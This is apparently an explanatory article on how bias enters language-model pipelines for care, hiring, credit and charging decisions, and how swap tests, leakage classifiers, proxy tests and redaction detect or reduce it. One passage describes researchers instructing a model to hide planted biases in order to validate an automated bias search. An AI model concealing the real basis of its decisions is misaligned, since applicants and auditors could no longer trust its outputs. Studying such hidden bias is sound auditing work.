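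The word list is crude, since "control" made up more than a third of all matches in the drafts and much of that was probably harmless, as in "blood pressure control". Some of the individual changes are more revealing. Clinicians added "apparently" 853 times, and added "refused" 109 times but removed it only 12 times. The comparison also leaves out 32,034 cases in which the final section was empty, which may include drafts that clinicians thought too poor to edit. Zhou and colleagues did not break the results down by patient group, so they don't show whether clinicians added more of this language to some groups' notes. Earlier studies they cite did find more negative wording in notes about some ethnic minorities.

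Such notes can sway models that read them later. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral case descriptions for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then reworded up to 21 passages in each to express doubt, blame or contempt. In one example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Test results and vital signs stayed the same. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose among four levels of care.

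All nine models recommended less care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the results significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the effect more than having it rewrite the note neutrally before deciding, but neither removed it.

Changing the patient's race, sex or age affected the models' recommendations much less than changing the wording did. A swap test that altered only the demographic details would therefore have detected few problems with these models. But if clinicians use more doubtful or blaming language about one group, the wording becomes a proxy for group membership, and the models will recommend less care for that group even when the input doesn't identify it.

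Some of the effect may not be bias, because a few of the rewordings slightly changed the facts as well as the tone. For instance, "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a doctor might reasonably respond differently to "frequently" than to "sometimes".

Huang and colleagues tested treatment choices rather than extraction, but one of their examples shows how a note's wording could change what is entered on a form. The neutral note describes a man who can't take his medicine consistently because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The stigmatising version calls him "intermittently noncompliant" and puts his "trouble" getting there in quotation marks. A model might turn the neutral note into "transport: problem" and the other into "adherence: poor". The first value could get him a lift to the pharmacy, while the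 second could count against him under a rule for who qualifies for treatment.

### Job titles and degrees

Normalisation can lose information that the model extracted correctly. When a job misses the 0.45 threshold for an occupation code, Johary and colleagues' pipeline tries again using the language model's standardised title and a threshold of 0.85. This second attempt matched only 0.1% of job entries, so almost all those that failed the first were labelled "unknown".

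A feldsher is a health worker in Ukraine and several other countries who diagnoses and treats patients without being a doctor. For a feldsher with ten years of experience, the classifier might propose a suitable code with a confidence of 0.40, just too low to be accepted. If the language model then changes her title to "nurse", the classifier may well be more than 85% confident, and the record will give her the wrong occupation. If the model keeps "feldsher", the confidence may stay too low and her job will become "unknown". A rule that requires three years of health-care experience would then count her ten years as zero, although it would count them if she were recorded as a nurse.

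The 6.9% of jobs coded as "unknown" come to roughly 137,500 entries. If these were scattered at random, about 30% of people with five jobs, the median in the dataset, would have at least one. They are unlikely to be random, however, because unusual titles are harder to classify. Some unusual job titles and foreign colleges may also have been removed before the model processed the text, because the Flemish employment service masked rare terms as well as personal details to protect privacy before sharing the résumés.

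Qualifications go through a similar process and end up as PhD, Master, Bachelor, Secondary or None. A German engineer might hold a Diplom, the long university degree that bachelor's and master's degrees mostly replaced in the 2000s. If the language model classifies it as equivalent to a master's, the record is correct. If the model leaves the level blank, the software searches the degree title for keywords, but the published list doesn't include "Diplom", so the result could be "None". The pipeline then takes the highest level anywhere on the résumé. If the engineer also listed a secondary school, the record would show "Secondary", two levels too low. Since the Diplom is now rare among recent graduates, the error would affect older applicants as well as foreign ones.

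Mistakes can also favour the applicant. The list counts "Lic." as a master's degree, which is right for the old Belgian licentiate. But a Portuguese licenciatura is now a first degree, so an applicant who abbreviated it to "Lic." could get credit for a master's degree.

Another step clearly depends on age. The cleaning software removes any job that lasted more than 40 years because it assumes the dates are wrong. It would delete the entire career of someone who joined a firm at 18 and left at 60. Unless the dates really are wrong, this can happen only to people in their mid-fifties or older.

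The feldsher and engineer cases are risks rather than findings, because Johary and colleagues do not report errors or "unknown" rates by national origin, age or sex. They call for rigorous fairness testing across demographic groups before any deployment. The extraction form already records each person's native language, so as a first check the researchers could compare how often jobs become "unknown" for native Dutch speakers and for everyone else.

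## Testing the pipeline

If jobs became "unknown" more often for people whose first language isn't Dutch, Johary and colleagues wouldn't know from that alone whether the language model, the occupation classifier or the jobs themselves had caused the difference. A swap test can isolate the software's effect, because the two versions of each document differ in only one respect.

### Building the pairs

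The tester runs both versions of each document through every step of the pipeline. Nobody needs to know the real applicants' race or sex, because the tester chooses which race or sex each version indicates.

Changing the attribute without changing the facts is the hard part. Longer notes are more likely to mention a sex-specific illness or experience, which is one reason Rickman excluded notes of more than 500 words. Without such notes, the test can't show how a model handles cases such as domestic violence, where a person's sex may matter a great deal.

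Each swap also needs a control. In *EQUITRIAGE*, one version changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which isolates the effect of the stated sex. Another replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", also typically a Black woman's name, to measure the effect of changing the name but not the group. The hiring studies by Nghiem and Gao and their colleagues lack this comparison. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses two names per group for a similar reason. With only one, an unusual response to "Keisha" could be mistaken for a response to Black women in general.

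Rewording a note can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a test on 919 medical cases in which changing demographic details altered the answers about as often as rewording did. The paper also repeats an earlier experiment that seemed to show racial bias. In the repeat, four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant effect from rewording alone. A council could therefore make a third version of Mrs Smith's note, changing "one-bedroom flat" to "flat with one bedroom", and count how often such edits change the mobility field.

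*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a cruder control, replacing random words near the swapped detail 20 times per case. A case counts as a "win" if the swap changed the answer and at least one of the random replacements did not, and a win rate above 55% counts as evidence of bias. A swap that changed 20% of answers could therefore never have a win rate above 20%, even if the random replacements never changed an answer. Comparing the two rates of change directly would be better. Random replacements can also change the facts of a case, which a careful rewording avoids.

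### Separating bias from noise

The tester also needs to run some documents twice unchanged to measure the noise floor, which is how often identical runs disagree. They can disagree even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of models that recommend clinical actions, three of the four models run on local computers had no disagreements at this setting. The fourth had a disagreement rate of 2.7%, and a model hosted elsewhere had a rate of 2.3%. The noise floor depends on the model, its settings and the system that runs it, so a council would have to measure it again after changing any of these.

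In the earlier hypothetical example, the council's model recorded "severe" for 95% of the men with severe needs and 85% of the women with severe needs. Suppose the council makes a male and a female version of each of the 2,000 notes. For 90 notes, only the male version produces "severe", and for 10 notes, only the female version does. Swapping gender therefore changes 5% of the answers, while rerunning unchanged notes changes 1%.

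If sex made no difference, the 100 changed pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-10)^2}{90+10} = 64$$

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so 64 is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

*Instability Floors* recommends reporting both the noise floor and a test of direction, because either can mislead on its own. If the 100 changed pairs had split 50–50, McNemar's test would have detected no directional effect, even though the swap changed five times as many answers as a rerun did. If reruns had also changed 5% of answers, the swap would have seemed to have no effect beyond noise, but a 90–10 split in favour of men would still have revealed a bias, since random changes would favour men and women about equally.

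Using pairs makes the test efficient. A random sample of 400 notes would produce about 20 changed pairs, and if sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about four times in 10,000. But a very small test can't reach significance at the 5% level, which takes at least six changed pairs even if every change goes the same way. A council that tried 50 notes would probably see two or three changes and might wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

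*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* guards against this mistake by reporting the smallest effect its sample could detect. It also sets equivalence margins. An equivalence margin is the largest difference the tester considers unimportant, for example one percentage point. The tester calls two groups' results equivalent only if the whole range of plausible differences falls within that margin.

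McNemar's test suits fields with two values. For scores and lengths, Nghiem and colleagues used a paired permutation test. If the applicant's sex makes no difference, the labels "male" and "female" within each pair are interchangeable. A program can therefore swap the labels in a random selection of pairs, recalculate the average gap between men and women, and do this 1,000 times. If only 10 of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. Labels move only between versions of the same document, so differences between strong and weak applicants can't distort the result. (With eight names per résumé, Nghiem and colleagues shuffled all eight.)

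Testing many fields, groups and models creates a further problem. *When Names Change Verdicts* reports 330 tests, of which about 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.00015. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can hide real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used both in that paper and by Rickman, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position *k* this limit:

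$$\frac{k}{330} \times 0.05$$

The tenth smallest therefore has a limit of about 0.0015. The tester finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms, which is reasonable for a council that will investigate each one anyway.

### Rerunning as a warning sign

A council can't build a swap test for every letter it receives, but it can run the model on each letter twice. In the job applications discussed earlier, 72% to 88% of the cases in which a new name caused an unusually large shift also shifted that much on a rerun, compared with 18% to 21% of all applications. Nghiem and colleagues' published rates also imply that nearly every application with a large shift on a rerun had one when the name changed. An employer could therefore rerun each summary, without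 knowing anyone's race or sex, and send the unstable ones to a person.

This check would probably catch fewer cases in practice. Nghiem and colleagues counted an application as unstable if a rerun caused a large shift under any of its eight names. An employer has only the applicant's real name, so it has one chance to notice the problem instead of eight. Rerunning also can't reveal a consistent bias, because a model that understates Mrs Smith's needs every time looks stable.

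### Leakage classifiers

A leakage classifier is trained to predict people's sex or race from the pipeline's output. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) used one on German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They combined each of 30 real job-matching profiles with 40 names and had several language models write 1,200 résumés each, one for every combination. They then deleted the names, made the job titles gender-neutral, and trained a classifier to predict whether the model had received a man's name or a woman's.

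The classifier counts how often each word appears in a résumé and multiplies the count by

$$\log\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}}\right) + 1$$

where *N* is the number of résumés and df is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in all 1,200 is multiplied by 1 and a word that appears in only 12 by 5.6, so distinctive words count for more. Logistic regression then gives each word a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of words that a person can read. More complex classifiers might detect more, but Leininger and colleagues wanted to see which words gave the applicant's sex away.

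They trained the classifier on 80% of the résumés and tested it on the rest, keeping all the résumés from one profile on the same side of the split. This prevents the classifier from guessing correctly just by recognising a profile. For example, if a council used three notes about Mrs Smith for training and a fourth for testing, the classifier could recognise her from the details of her flat and correctly guess "woman" without having learned anything about how the model describes women in general. However, keeping profiles together makes the test set less varied than it looks. The 240 test résumés come from only six of the 30 profiles, so they describe only six sets of qualifications.

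Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when half the résumés have men's names. If 70% of applicants are women, always answering "woman" gives an accuracy of 70%, so a score of 72% would be only slightly better than ignoring the résumés. The AUC for guessing is 0.5 whatever the mix, so AUC is easier to compare across datasets.

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the text reveals nothing. The classifier ignores word order, for instance, which a language model filling in a form from the same text can use. The score can also be high when preprocessing has added nothing, because men and women have different illnesses and careers, and accurate summaries will reflect this. Leininger and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every name the same profiles, and a council could do the same by training the classifier on the outputs from swapped notes.

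### Proxy capacity

A classifier's score is an average over everyone, so it can hide one value that gives a few people away. The test that Sharma proposed in November 2026 looks for such values. It flags a field X as a proxy for a group if, for some value or range of values,

$$P(Z=1 \mid X) \ge T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Z = 1 means that a person belongs to the group, and π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence that the tester requires, and it has a simple meaning. A value reaches B = 19 if members of the group are 19 times as likely to have it as other people. With B set at 19, the thresholds are:

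| Group's share of applicants (π) | Threshold (T) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82.6% |
| 3% | 37.0% |

If half the applicants are women, the test flags a value when at least 95% of the people who have it are women. For an ethnic group that makes up 3% of applicants, the threshold is 37%. If the threshold were 95% for every group, the test would hardly ever flag a proxy for a small minority, because members of the 3% group would have to be about 614 times as likely as others to have the value.

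Average correlation can miss a cluster of people in the middle of a range. Suppose that mothers returning to work cluster at employment gaps of 9 to 14 months, while shorter and longer gaps are equally common among men and women. The share of women rises and then falls as the gap lengthens, so the correlation could be close to zero. Sharma simulated such a cluster with 10,000 records, 20% of which belonged to the group. In the tenth of the records that most revealed group membership, 86% of people belonged to the group, above the threshold of 82.6%. Yet the correlation was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52.

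Mutual information can overlook rare values for a similar reason. In a census dataset, Sharma found that the value "United States" for native country had more mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did. The proxy-capacity test flagged the three Asian countries.

Very small groups of records can cause false alarms. If three applicants share a rare diagnosis and all are men, the observed share of men is 100%, but that could easily be a coincidence. Sharma suggests using a cautious lower estimate instead, which would be about 56% here. The test also checks only one field at a time, so it can't detect pairs of fields that identify men only when combined, such as marital status and loan purpose in the German credit data.

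The tester chooses B, and that choice matters more than any of these refinements. Sharma uses 19 in one illustration and 3 in another, and suggests comparing a field with ones that the organisation already accepts, such as credit scores. A company could therefore choose a value of B that all its fields pass. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The arithmetic is still sound, but lenders have an obvious interest in a test whose strictness they can set.

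### Outcome rates

The simplest test compares outcomes across groups after the rule has run. It uses each applicant's outcome and group to compute the adverse impact ratio. This ratio reflects the combined effects of the model, the default for blank fields and the threshold, as well as any differences in how staff write about men and women, which a swap test misses. Because the effects are combined, the ratio can't show which of them caused a gap.

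It also needs far more cases than a swap test. The council in the care example approves 38% of men and 34% of women, and it would need about 4,500 applicants to have an 80% chance of finding that gap statistically significant.

Outcome rates can be similar across groups even when a leakage classifier can predict the protected attribute from other data. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict which of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. The ratios between men's and women's results were close to 1, with the best at 0.99. But separate classifiers predicted customers' sex from the other fields with an AUC of up to 0.65, performing best when those fields included age and marital status.

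Navya and colleagues show that deleting the sex field leaves information about sex in the data. They conclude that the models contain hidden bias, but their result doesn't show that the credit models used this information against women. Age and marital status can reveal something about a customer's sex and still predict default equally well for everyone. The near-equal ratios don't settle the question either, because error rates can differ even when totals are equal.

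### The four tests on the care example

In the care example, only the swap test detects the fault. The outcome rates pass the four-fifths test, as before. A leakage classifier given only the severity field is right 52% of the time, and on a test set of 400 people, random guessing would do at least as well more than a fifth of the time. The proxy-capacity test would miss the fault even with B set at 3, which lowers the threshold to 75%.

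Even the swap test works only if the model is reacting to words such as "Mrs" and "she". Suppose social workers write "manages with support" about women and "cannot manage alone" about men with the same difficulty. Both versions of each note would contain the same phrase, so the swap would not change the decision. To detect this bias, the council would have to compare its decisions with people's true needs, for example by sending an independent assessor to visit a random sample of those it refused. About 3% of the refused men and 9% of the refused women have severe needs. Visiting about 260 of each would give the council an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of home visits, but they would also find some people who were wrongly refused care.

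The tests can also flag a harmless field. Suppose the form has a field for the main diagnosis, and 40 of the 1,000 men have "prostate cancer" there. A second rule offers memory support to anyone whose diagnosis is dementia, which is equally common in both sexes in this example. The field reveals the sex of those 40 men, but the rule treats prostate cancer the same as every other diagnosis except dementia.

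| Test | Severity field (harmful) | Diagnosis field (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Finds a bias against women | Finds nothing |
| Leakage classifier | 52% accuracy | 52% accuracy |
| Proxy capacity, threshold 95% | 52.8%, not flagged | 100%, flagged |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.895, passes | About 1, passes |

The leakage classifier gives both fields the same score, and the proxy-capacity test flags only the diagnosis, which is harmless. The swap test would leave out the 40 notes about prostate cancer, since changing the sex would make them impossible. Deleting the diagnosis would not change any decisions, and it could deprive care staff of information they need. The flag is still a useful reminder that the diagnosis could start to matter if the council rewrites the rule or passes the whole form to another language model.

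### When nobody has recorded race

Leakage classifiers, the proxy-capacity test and outcome rates all require the tester to know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations don't have this information, partly because data protection law limits the collection of sensitive data. They can estimate race from surnames and addresses using BISG, a similar method or a language model.

Wrong labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a rule approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and a tenth of those labelled white are really Black, the measured rates will be 48% for Black applicants and 58.5% for white applicants. The measured ratio rises to 0.82, so the rule passes the four-fifths test although nobody's outcome has changed.

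Pipal and colleagues measured this effect on their North Carolina voters, whose race and party registration they knew. Among these voters, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. When the researchers assigned each voter the most likely race according to a tool, the estimated gap was 36% to 65% smaller, depending on the tool. When they used the tools' probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 60% chance of being Black counted as 0.6 of a Black voter, it was 58% to 81% smaller. BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and the outcome together, was much more accurate. Starting from BISG probabilities based on surname and county, it produced an estimate of 54.1 points.

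BIRDiE may not work as well for the pipelines discussed here, because it assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. A language model that reads names could easily violate this assumption, for example by treating a Black applicant called Latoya differently from a Black applicant called Heather.

A model can also distort the results by refusing to classify people. Claude Haiku 4.5 left half the voters unlabelled and labelled 89.3% of the rest correctly, the highest share of any tool. The Black voters for whom it answered "unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample, so those it did label were younger than Black voters overall. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was 10.3 years under Haiku's labels. Missing labels, rather than wrong ones, accounted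 for 4.4 of the six extra years.

A home-care audit based on such labels could lose many of the oldest Black applicants, who probably have some of the greatest needs. The remaining Black applicants would seem to need less care, so a low approval rate for them might look justified.

Pipal and colleagues used a small neural network to fill in the labels Haiku had left missing, which almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But the combined labels understated the gap in party registration by 26 points, compared with 19 for Haiku's labels alone. Filling in missing labels can therefore improve one estimate while making another worse. The researchers recommend checking the estimates on a smaller sample of people whose identity is known, and reporting how many members of each group the tool left out. Their figures come from one state and two outcomes, so the errors could be larger or smaller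 elsewhere.

Using estimated race also makes proxies harder to detect. If the estimates average 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a value whose holders are 95% members will appear to have only 86%. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to match, but this correction fails if the estimates were made using the field being tested, which might be a postcode. Disability is hard to estimate from names and addresses, so an organisation would have to ask people or rely on swap tests.

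### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

A tester normally starts with a list of attributes, but the model may be reacting to something that isn't on it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such influences, tried on seven models that made decisions about job interviews, loan approvals and student admissions.

The software groups the applications into ten clusters by similarity. A language model reads three applications from each cluster and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as how formally the applicant writes. For each feature, the software produces two versions of an application, one with more of the feature and one with less. Another model rejects a feature if the two versions also differ in other ways. It rejected 42% of the suggested features.

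The model under test then decides on both versions, first for a small sample and then for larger ones. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, checks whether the feature affects the decisions. The search drops any feature the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed, because someone could have spotted that influence by reading the model's reasoning.

The larger of two Gemma 3 models approved formally written loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, and approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often than those who didn't. For the smaller model, the gaps were 3.3 and 3.5 points. An auditor who swapped only names would have missed both effects. Neither formality nor fluency is a protected attribute, but both could be proxies for national origin, and an informal or awkward style could also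 reflect a disability such as dyslexia.

To check that the search worked, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise particular features and to either hide or disclose this. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 disclosed ones. It is less dependable for biases that nobody planted. In five searches of the same loan data, it found an effect of sex every time but an effect of English proficiency only four times. It can find only biases that the first model suggests, and because it looks for shifts in a consistent direction, it would miss instability that is equal in both directions.

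The experiments covered decisions, but the method can use any output that a program can measure. A council could count how often each feature changes the severity field from "some" to "severe". It should skip the step that drops openly stated influences, because a form normally contains no reasoning and the council would want to know about every irrelevant feature that changes a field. Social workers could also suggest features to test, such as whether Mrs Smith or her daughter described the problem.

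## Removing the signal: anonymisation and other repairs

When a test shows that a protected attribute is changing a field, the usual remedy is to delete names and gendered words. How well this works depends largely on when it happens. If a council deletes "Mrs" and "she" from Mrs Smith's note before the model reads it, those words can't affect the summary. Deleting them from the finished summary doesn't undo any effect they had on the rest of its wording.

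### Deleting the name too late

The German résumés by Leininger and colleagues show what information remains when names are removed only after the models have written the text. The researchers also neutralised gendered job titles, so "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) both became "Kauf-mann/-frau". The table shows how often a simple leakage classifier could still identify the kind of name the model had seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

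| Model that wrote the résumé | Man's or woman's name | German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |

The classifier needed few words to do this, about five on average for GPT-4o mini. The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which appeared more often in résumés with women's names. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use "Fachmann" and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The neutralising script merged "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" alone, so the word choice still revealed the sex. Merging all three words would probably have lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the researchers didn't try it, and a later model may use different words for men and women.

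Deleting the signal after the model has filled in a form can't undo its effect on the other entries either. If "Mrs" led the model to enter "mobility: some limitation", removing "Mrs" from the form doesn't restore the 2 points Mrs Smith lost.

Leininger and colleagues caution that recovering someone's sex from a résumé doesn't prove that an employer will treat them differently. A rule that counts years of experience would treat a "Fachkraft" and a "Fachmann" alike. But a keyword search for "Fachmann" would miss the "Fachkraft", and an occupation classifier might classify the two differently because "Fachkraft" can mean any skilled worker.

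They advise applicants who use a model to write a résumé to leave their name out of the prompt. In this experiment, that would have removed the signal completely, because only the names distinguished the men from the women, but real documents usually contain other clues to a person's gender.

### What remains without the name

How much those clues reveal varies a lot. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) examines 8,992 letters written for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. The researchers hid the applicants' names and replaced every male word with its female equivalent, so that "he" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority". They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's sex. The models were right 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% for one of them when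 the pronouns were left in.

Replacing the obvious words removed most of the signal. We can measure what remained by averaging the share of women's letters and the share of men's letters that a model labels correctly. Guessing gives an average of 50%, and the three models scored 55% to 57%. This measure is more informative than the "up to 68%" in the paper's abstract, because 69% of the letters were for men and answering "man" every time would have been correct slightly more often.

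Alexander and colleagues then masked about 60 more words that seemed to reveal the applicant's sex. This had almost no effect on two of the models, which still scored 54% to 57%. The third, Llama 2, appeared to improve to 69% accuracy, but only because it had begun to answer "man" for almost every letter. The masked words included "research", "leadership" and "anesthesia", which are presumably relevant to a training programme in anaesthesiology. Alexander and colleagues accept that masking can damage a letter's content and grammar, and suggest that it suits machine readers better than human ones. But filling in a form with a model also requires some of that content, such as whether the applicant has done research.

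Résumés can reveal far more than these letters did. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build his own computers. The models they tested scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, at identifying both ethnicity and sex.

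For Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Sex became clear gradually, as the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies. The experiment doesn't show that deleting only the language line would hide ethnicity, because the researchers always removed languages last, when the other clues had already gone. A résumé that doesn't list Malay might still reveal ethnicity by mentioning a mosque.

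The extra details also affected results. Eighteen models scored every version of each résumé from 1 to 100. All the versions described equally qualified people, so they should have tied for the top score, but on average each group had a version with the top score for only about 30% of the jobs. The gap between the best and worst groups was much smaller, at about 6 percentage points, so much of the effect was instability. There was also a consistent direction, with Chinese men doing best and Malay women worst. Some activities might reasonably count in an applicant's favour, such as a robotics club for an engineer. But in a separate test where only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often with all four models, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

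These markers are deliberate stereotypes, so real résumés would usually be harder to classify. The remedy is still fairly easy. If a job requires neither languages nor hobbies, the employer can remove those sections before the model processes the résumé. This disadvantages applicants whose best evidence of a skill comes from volunteering.

### Redaction before a decision in California

California prosecutors already remove direct signs of race from case documents on a large scale before deciding whether to charge. Since January 2025, state law, as published by Counsel Stack, has required them to make an initial charging evaluation from these redacted documents before the ordinary one. According to *Justice without Sight?*, a law review article, a prosecutor who knows nothing about the case must carry out this first review. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood,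 2026) describes bc2, a redaction tool its authors developed. Prosecutors in 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using it, on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

The tool converts a police report into text, and a language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the narrative. The same model then replaces names, places and descriptions with placeholders such as "[Victim 3]". It has to distinguish "Will" the name from "will" the verb, and to remove "black" when it describes a suspect but not when it describes a car.

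The model therefore reads the names, which could cause the same problem as in the German résumés. To limit this, bc2 asks the model to return the original text with only the placeholders added, and software rejects the result if more than 10% of the characters differ in other ways. This limit is loose enough that, in a 300-word care note, the model could replace "cannot" with "has difficulty" and make many other changes. A council could set a lower limit, although Walia and colleagues found that a very low one rejects results for trivial changes, such as "a" becoming "an".

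The researchers tested the tool on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. It left at least one name, mention of race or physical description in 3.3% of them. The failure rate rises to 6.7% if missed locations are included. The first version had failed on 30.0% by that broader measure, partly because it missed police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The true failure rate may be somewhat higher than 6.7%, since the researchers used the same reports to find the mistakes and to measure the improvement.

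General-purpose redaction software did much worse. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, and Microsoft's Presidio in 71.3%. This strict standard, which fails a report of any length for one missed name, is the right one for a preprocessing pipeline because a single "Mrs Smith" is enough for a model to infer gender. The missed names may also be disproportionately foreign or unusual, since models recognise these less reliably.

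An earlier tool shows how much local testing matters. Computational Policy Lab's *blind charging* page describes pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County in which redaction obscured race "close to the theoretical limit". The 2019 version of the software needed tailoring to each area's reports. When Walia and colleagues ran it on the national sample without that tailoring, it left a name in 95.5% of the reports.

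Even perfect redaction would leave clues to race. Walia and colleagues had another language model, Grok 4.3, rate the clues in 1,445 reports. For each level of redaction, they left out the kinds of clue it should remove and used the remaining ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. An AUC of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than guessing.

| Information available | AUC within a county |
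|---|---|
| The whole report | 0.821 |
| After removing what the law requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only the alleged offence, county and similar basics | 0.529 |

The law requires prosecutors to remove names, race and skin colour but not addresses. Removing locations and the extra physical details eliminated 43% of the signal that remained above the bottom row. These figures assume that the tool never misses anything. An experienced local prosecutor might also guess better or worse than the statistical model did.

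One remaining clue is a victim's use of African American English, but the researchers think the victim's words should normally stay as spoken because the prosecutor needs an unaltered account. In a county where most suspects belong to one group, a prosecutor may also assume that the next suspect does too.

None of this shows that redaction makes charging decisions fairer. A randomised trial, *Blind Justice*, was registered with planned dates of January to June 2025. Walia and colleagues report that they have finished a trial of the effect on charging decisions, but they don't give its results. Redaction can also backfire. Leininger and colleagues cite a French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in which anonymising résumés made firms less likely to interview minority applicants. One explanation was that employers who knew an applicant's background had made allowances for weaknesses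 in the résumé.

### Facts that have to stay

Preprocessing can cause the same kind of harm if it hides a fact that explains another. A redaction tool might delete "maternity leave" from the account manager's résumé because the phrase reveals her sex. If she is then rejected for the 13-month gap, a caseworker who might have overridden the rejection cannot see the reason for the gap.

Sometimes a rule depends on the same fact that reveals a protected attribute. A housing rule might give priority to pregnant women, or reserve ground-floor flats for people who can't climb stairs. If the council's redaction tool deleted mentions of pregnancy because they reveal the applicant's sex, or of wheelchair use because they reveal a disability, these applicants would appear to have no special need. The people redaction should protect would lose out, and a swap test wouldn't detect this because the tool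 would delete the fact from both versions.

Deciding which fields each step needs is safer. The council could record pregnancy and access needs in their own fields, directly from the application form, and send only the remaining text to the model. The rule would still use those fields, but the model would not receive them when assessing, say, how urgently someone needs to move. Software could also replace "Mrs Smith" with "[Person 1]" before the model processes the note and restore her name afterwards.

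This separation has limits, because many facts affect more than one field. If the note omits that an applicant uses a wheelchair, the model can't assess how difficult their flat is for them. The council could adapt California's two-stage process to such cases by filling in a first version of the form from the redacted note and then having a person compare it with the full note. That would take staff time, which councils usually buy a model to save.

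### Quoting the source and leaving out the verdict

Other repairs restrict what the model can write. A prompt can require a quotation for every value:

```
mobility: severe limitation
evidence: "cannot move about her flat on her own"
```

Software can then search the note for the quoted words and reject the value if they aren't there. This would stop a model from guessing that Mrs Smith lives alone, unless it attached an irrelevant quotation. The quotation also gives a caseworker something to check in seconds, which the summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot did not.

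The model could quote accurately and still enter an unfair value. For example, it could quote the same words for Mr and Mrs Smith but enter "severe" for him and "some" for her. It could also leave out the most serious diagnosis, as Gemma's summaries did for some women. The quotation above contains "her", so a pipeline that passes the evidence to another model would restore the signal that redaction had removed.

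Strict quotation also discards reasonable inferences. If an applicant writes that she injects insulin before every meal, a person filling in the form would enter "diabetes". A model that must find the word in the text would leave the field blank, which would penalise people who describe their conditions in everyday language. Huijzer and Chen tried a version of this repair by telling the models to build summaries only from sentences or phrases in the original. They did not report its effect on bias, so the case for quotation rests mainly on how it should work in principle.

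Slightly more evidence supports separating facts from evaluation, since scores based on the evaluative sentence alone were the least stable in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues. An employer could drop that sentence and compare the facts with the job requirements in a separate step. Recruiters would have more work because they would no longer get a ready-made judgement, and any bias in the choice of facts would remain.

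If an employer keeps the evaluative sentence, some applicants face more risk than others. For each standard-deviation increase in the number of jobs on the résumé, the odds of a large shift when the name was changed rose by 17% to 58%, depending on the model and measure. Older applicants have usually had more jobs, so the instability might affect them more, although the study did not test age.

### Telling the model to be fair

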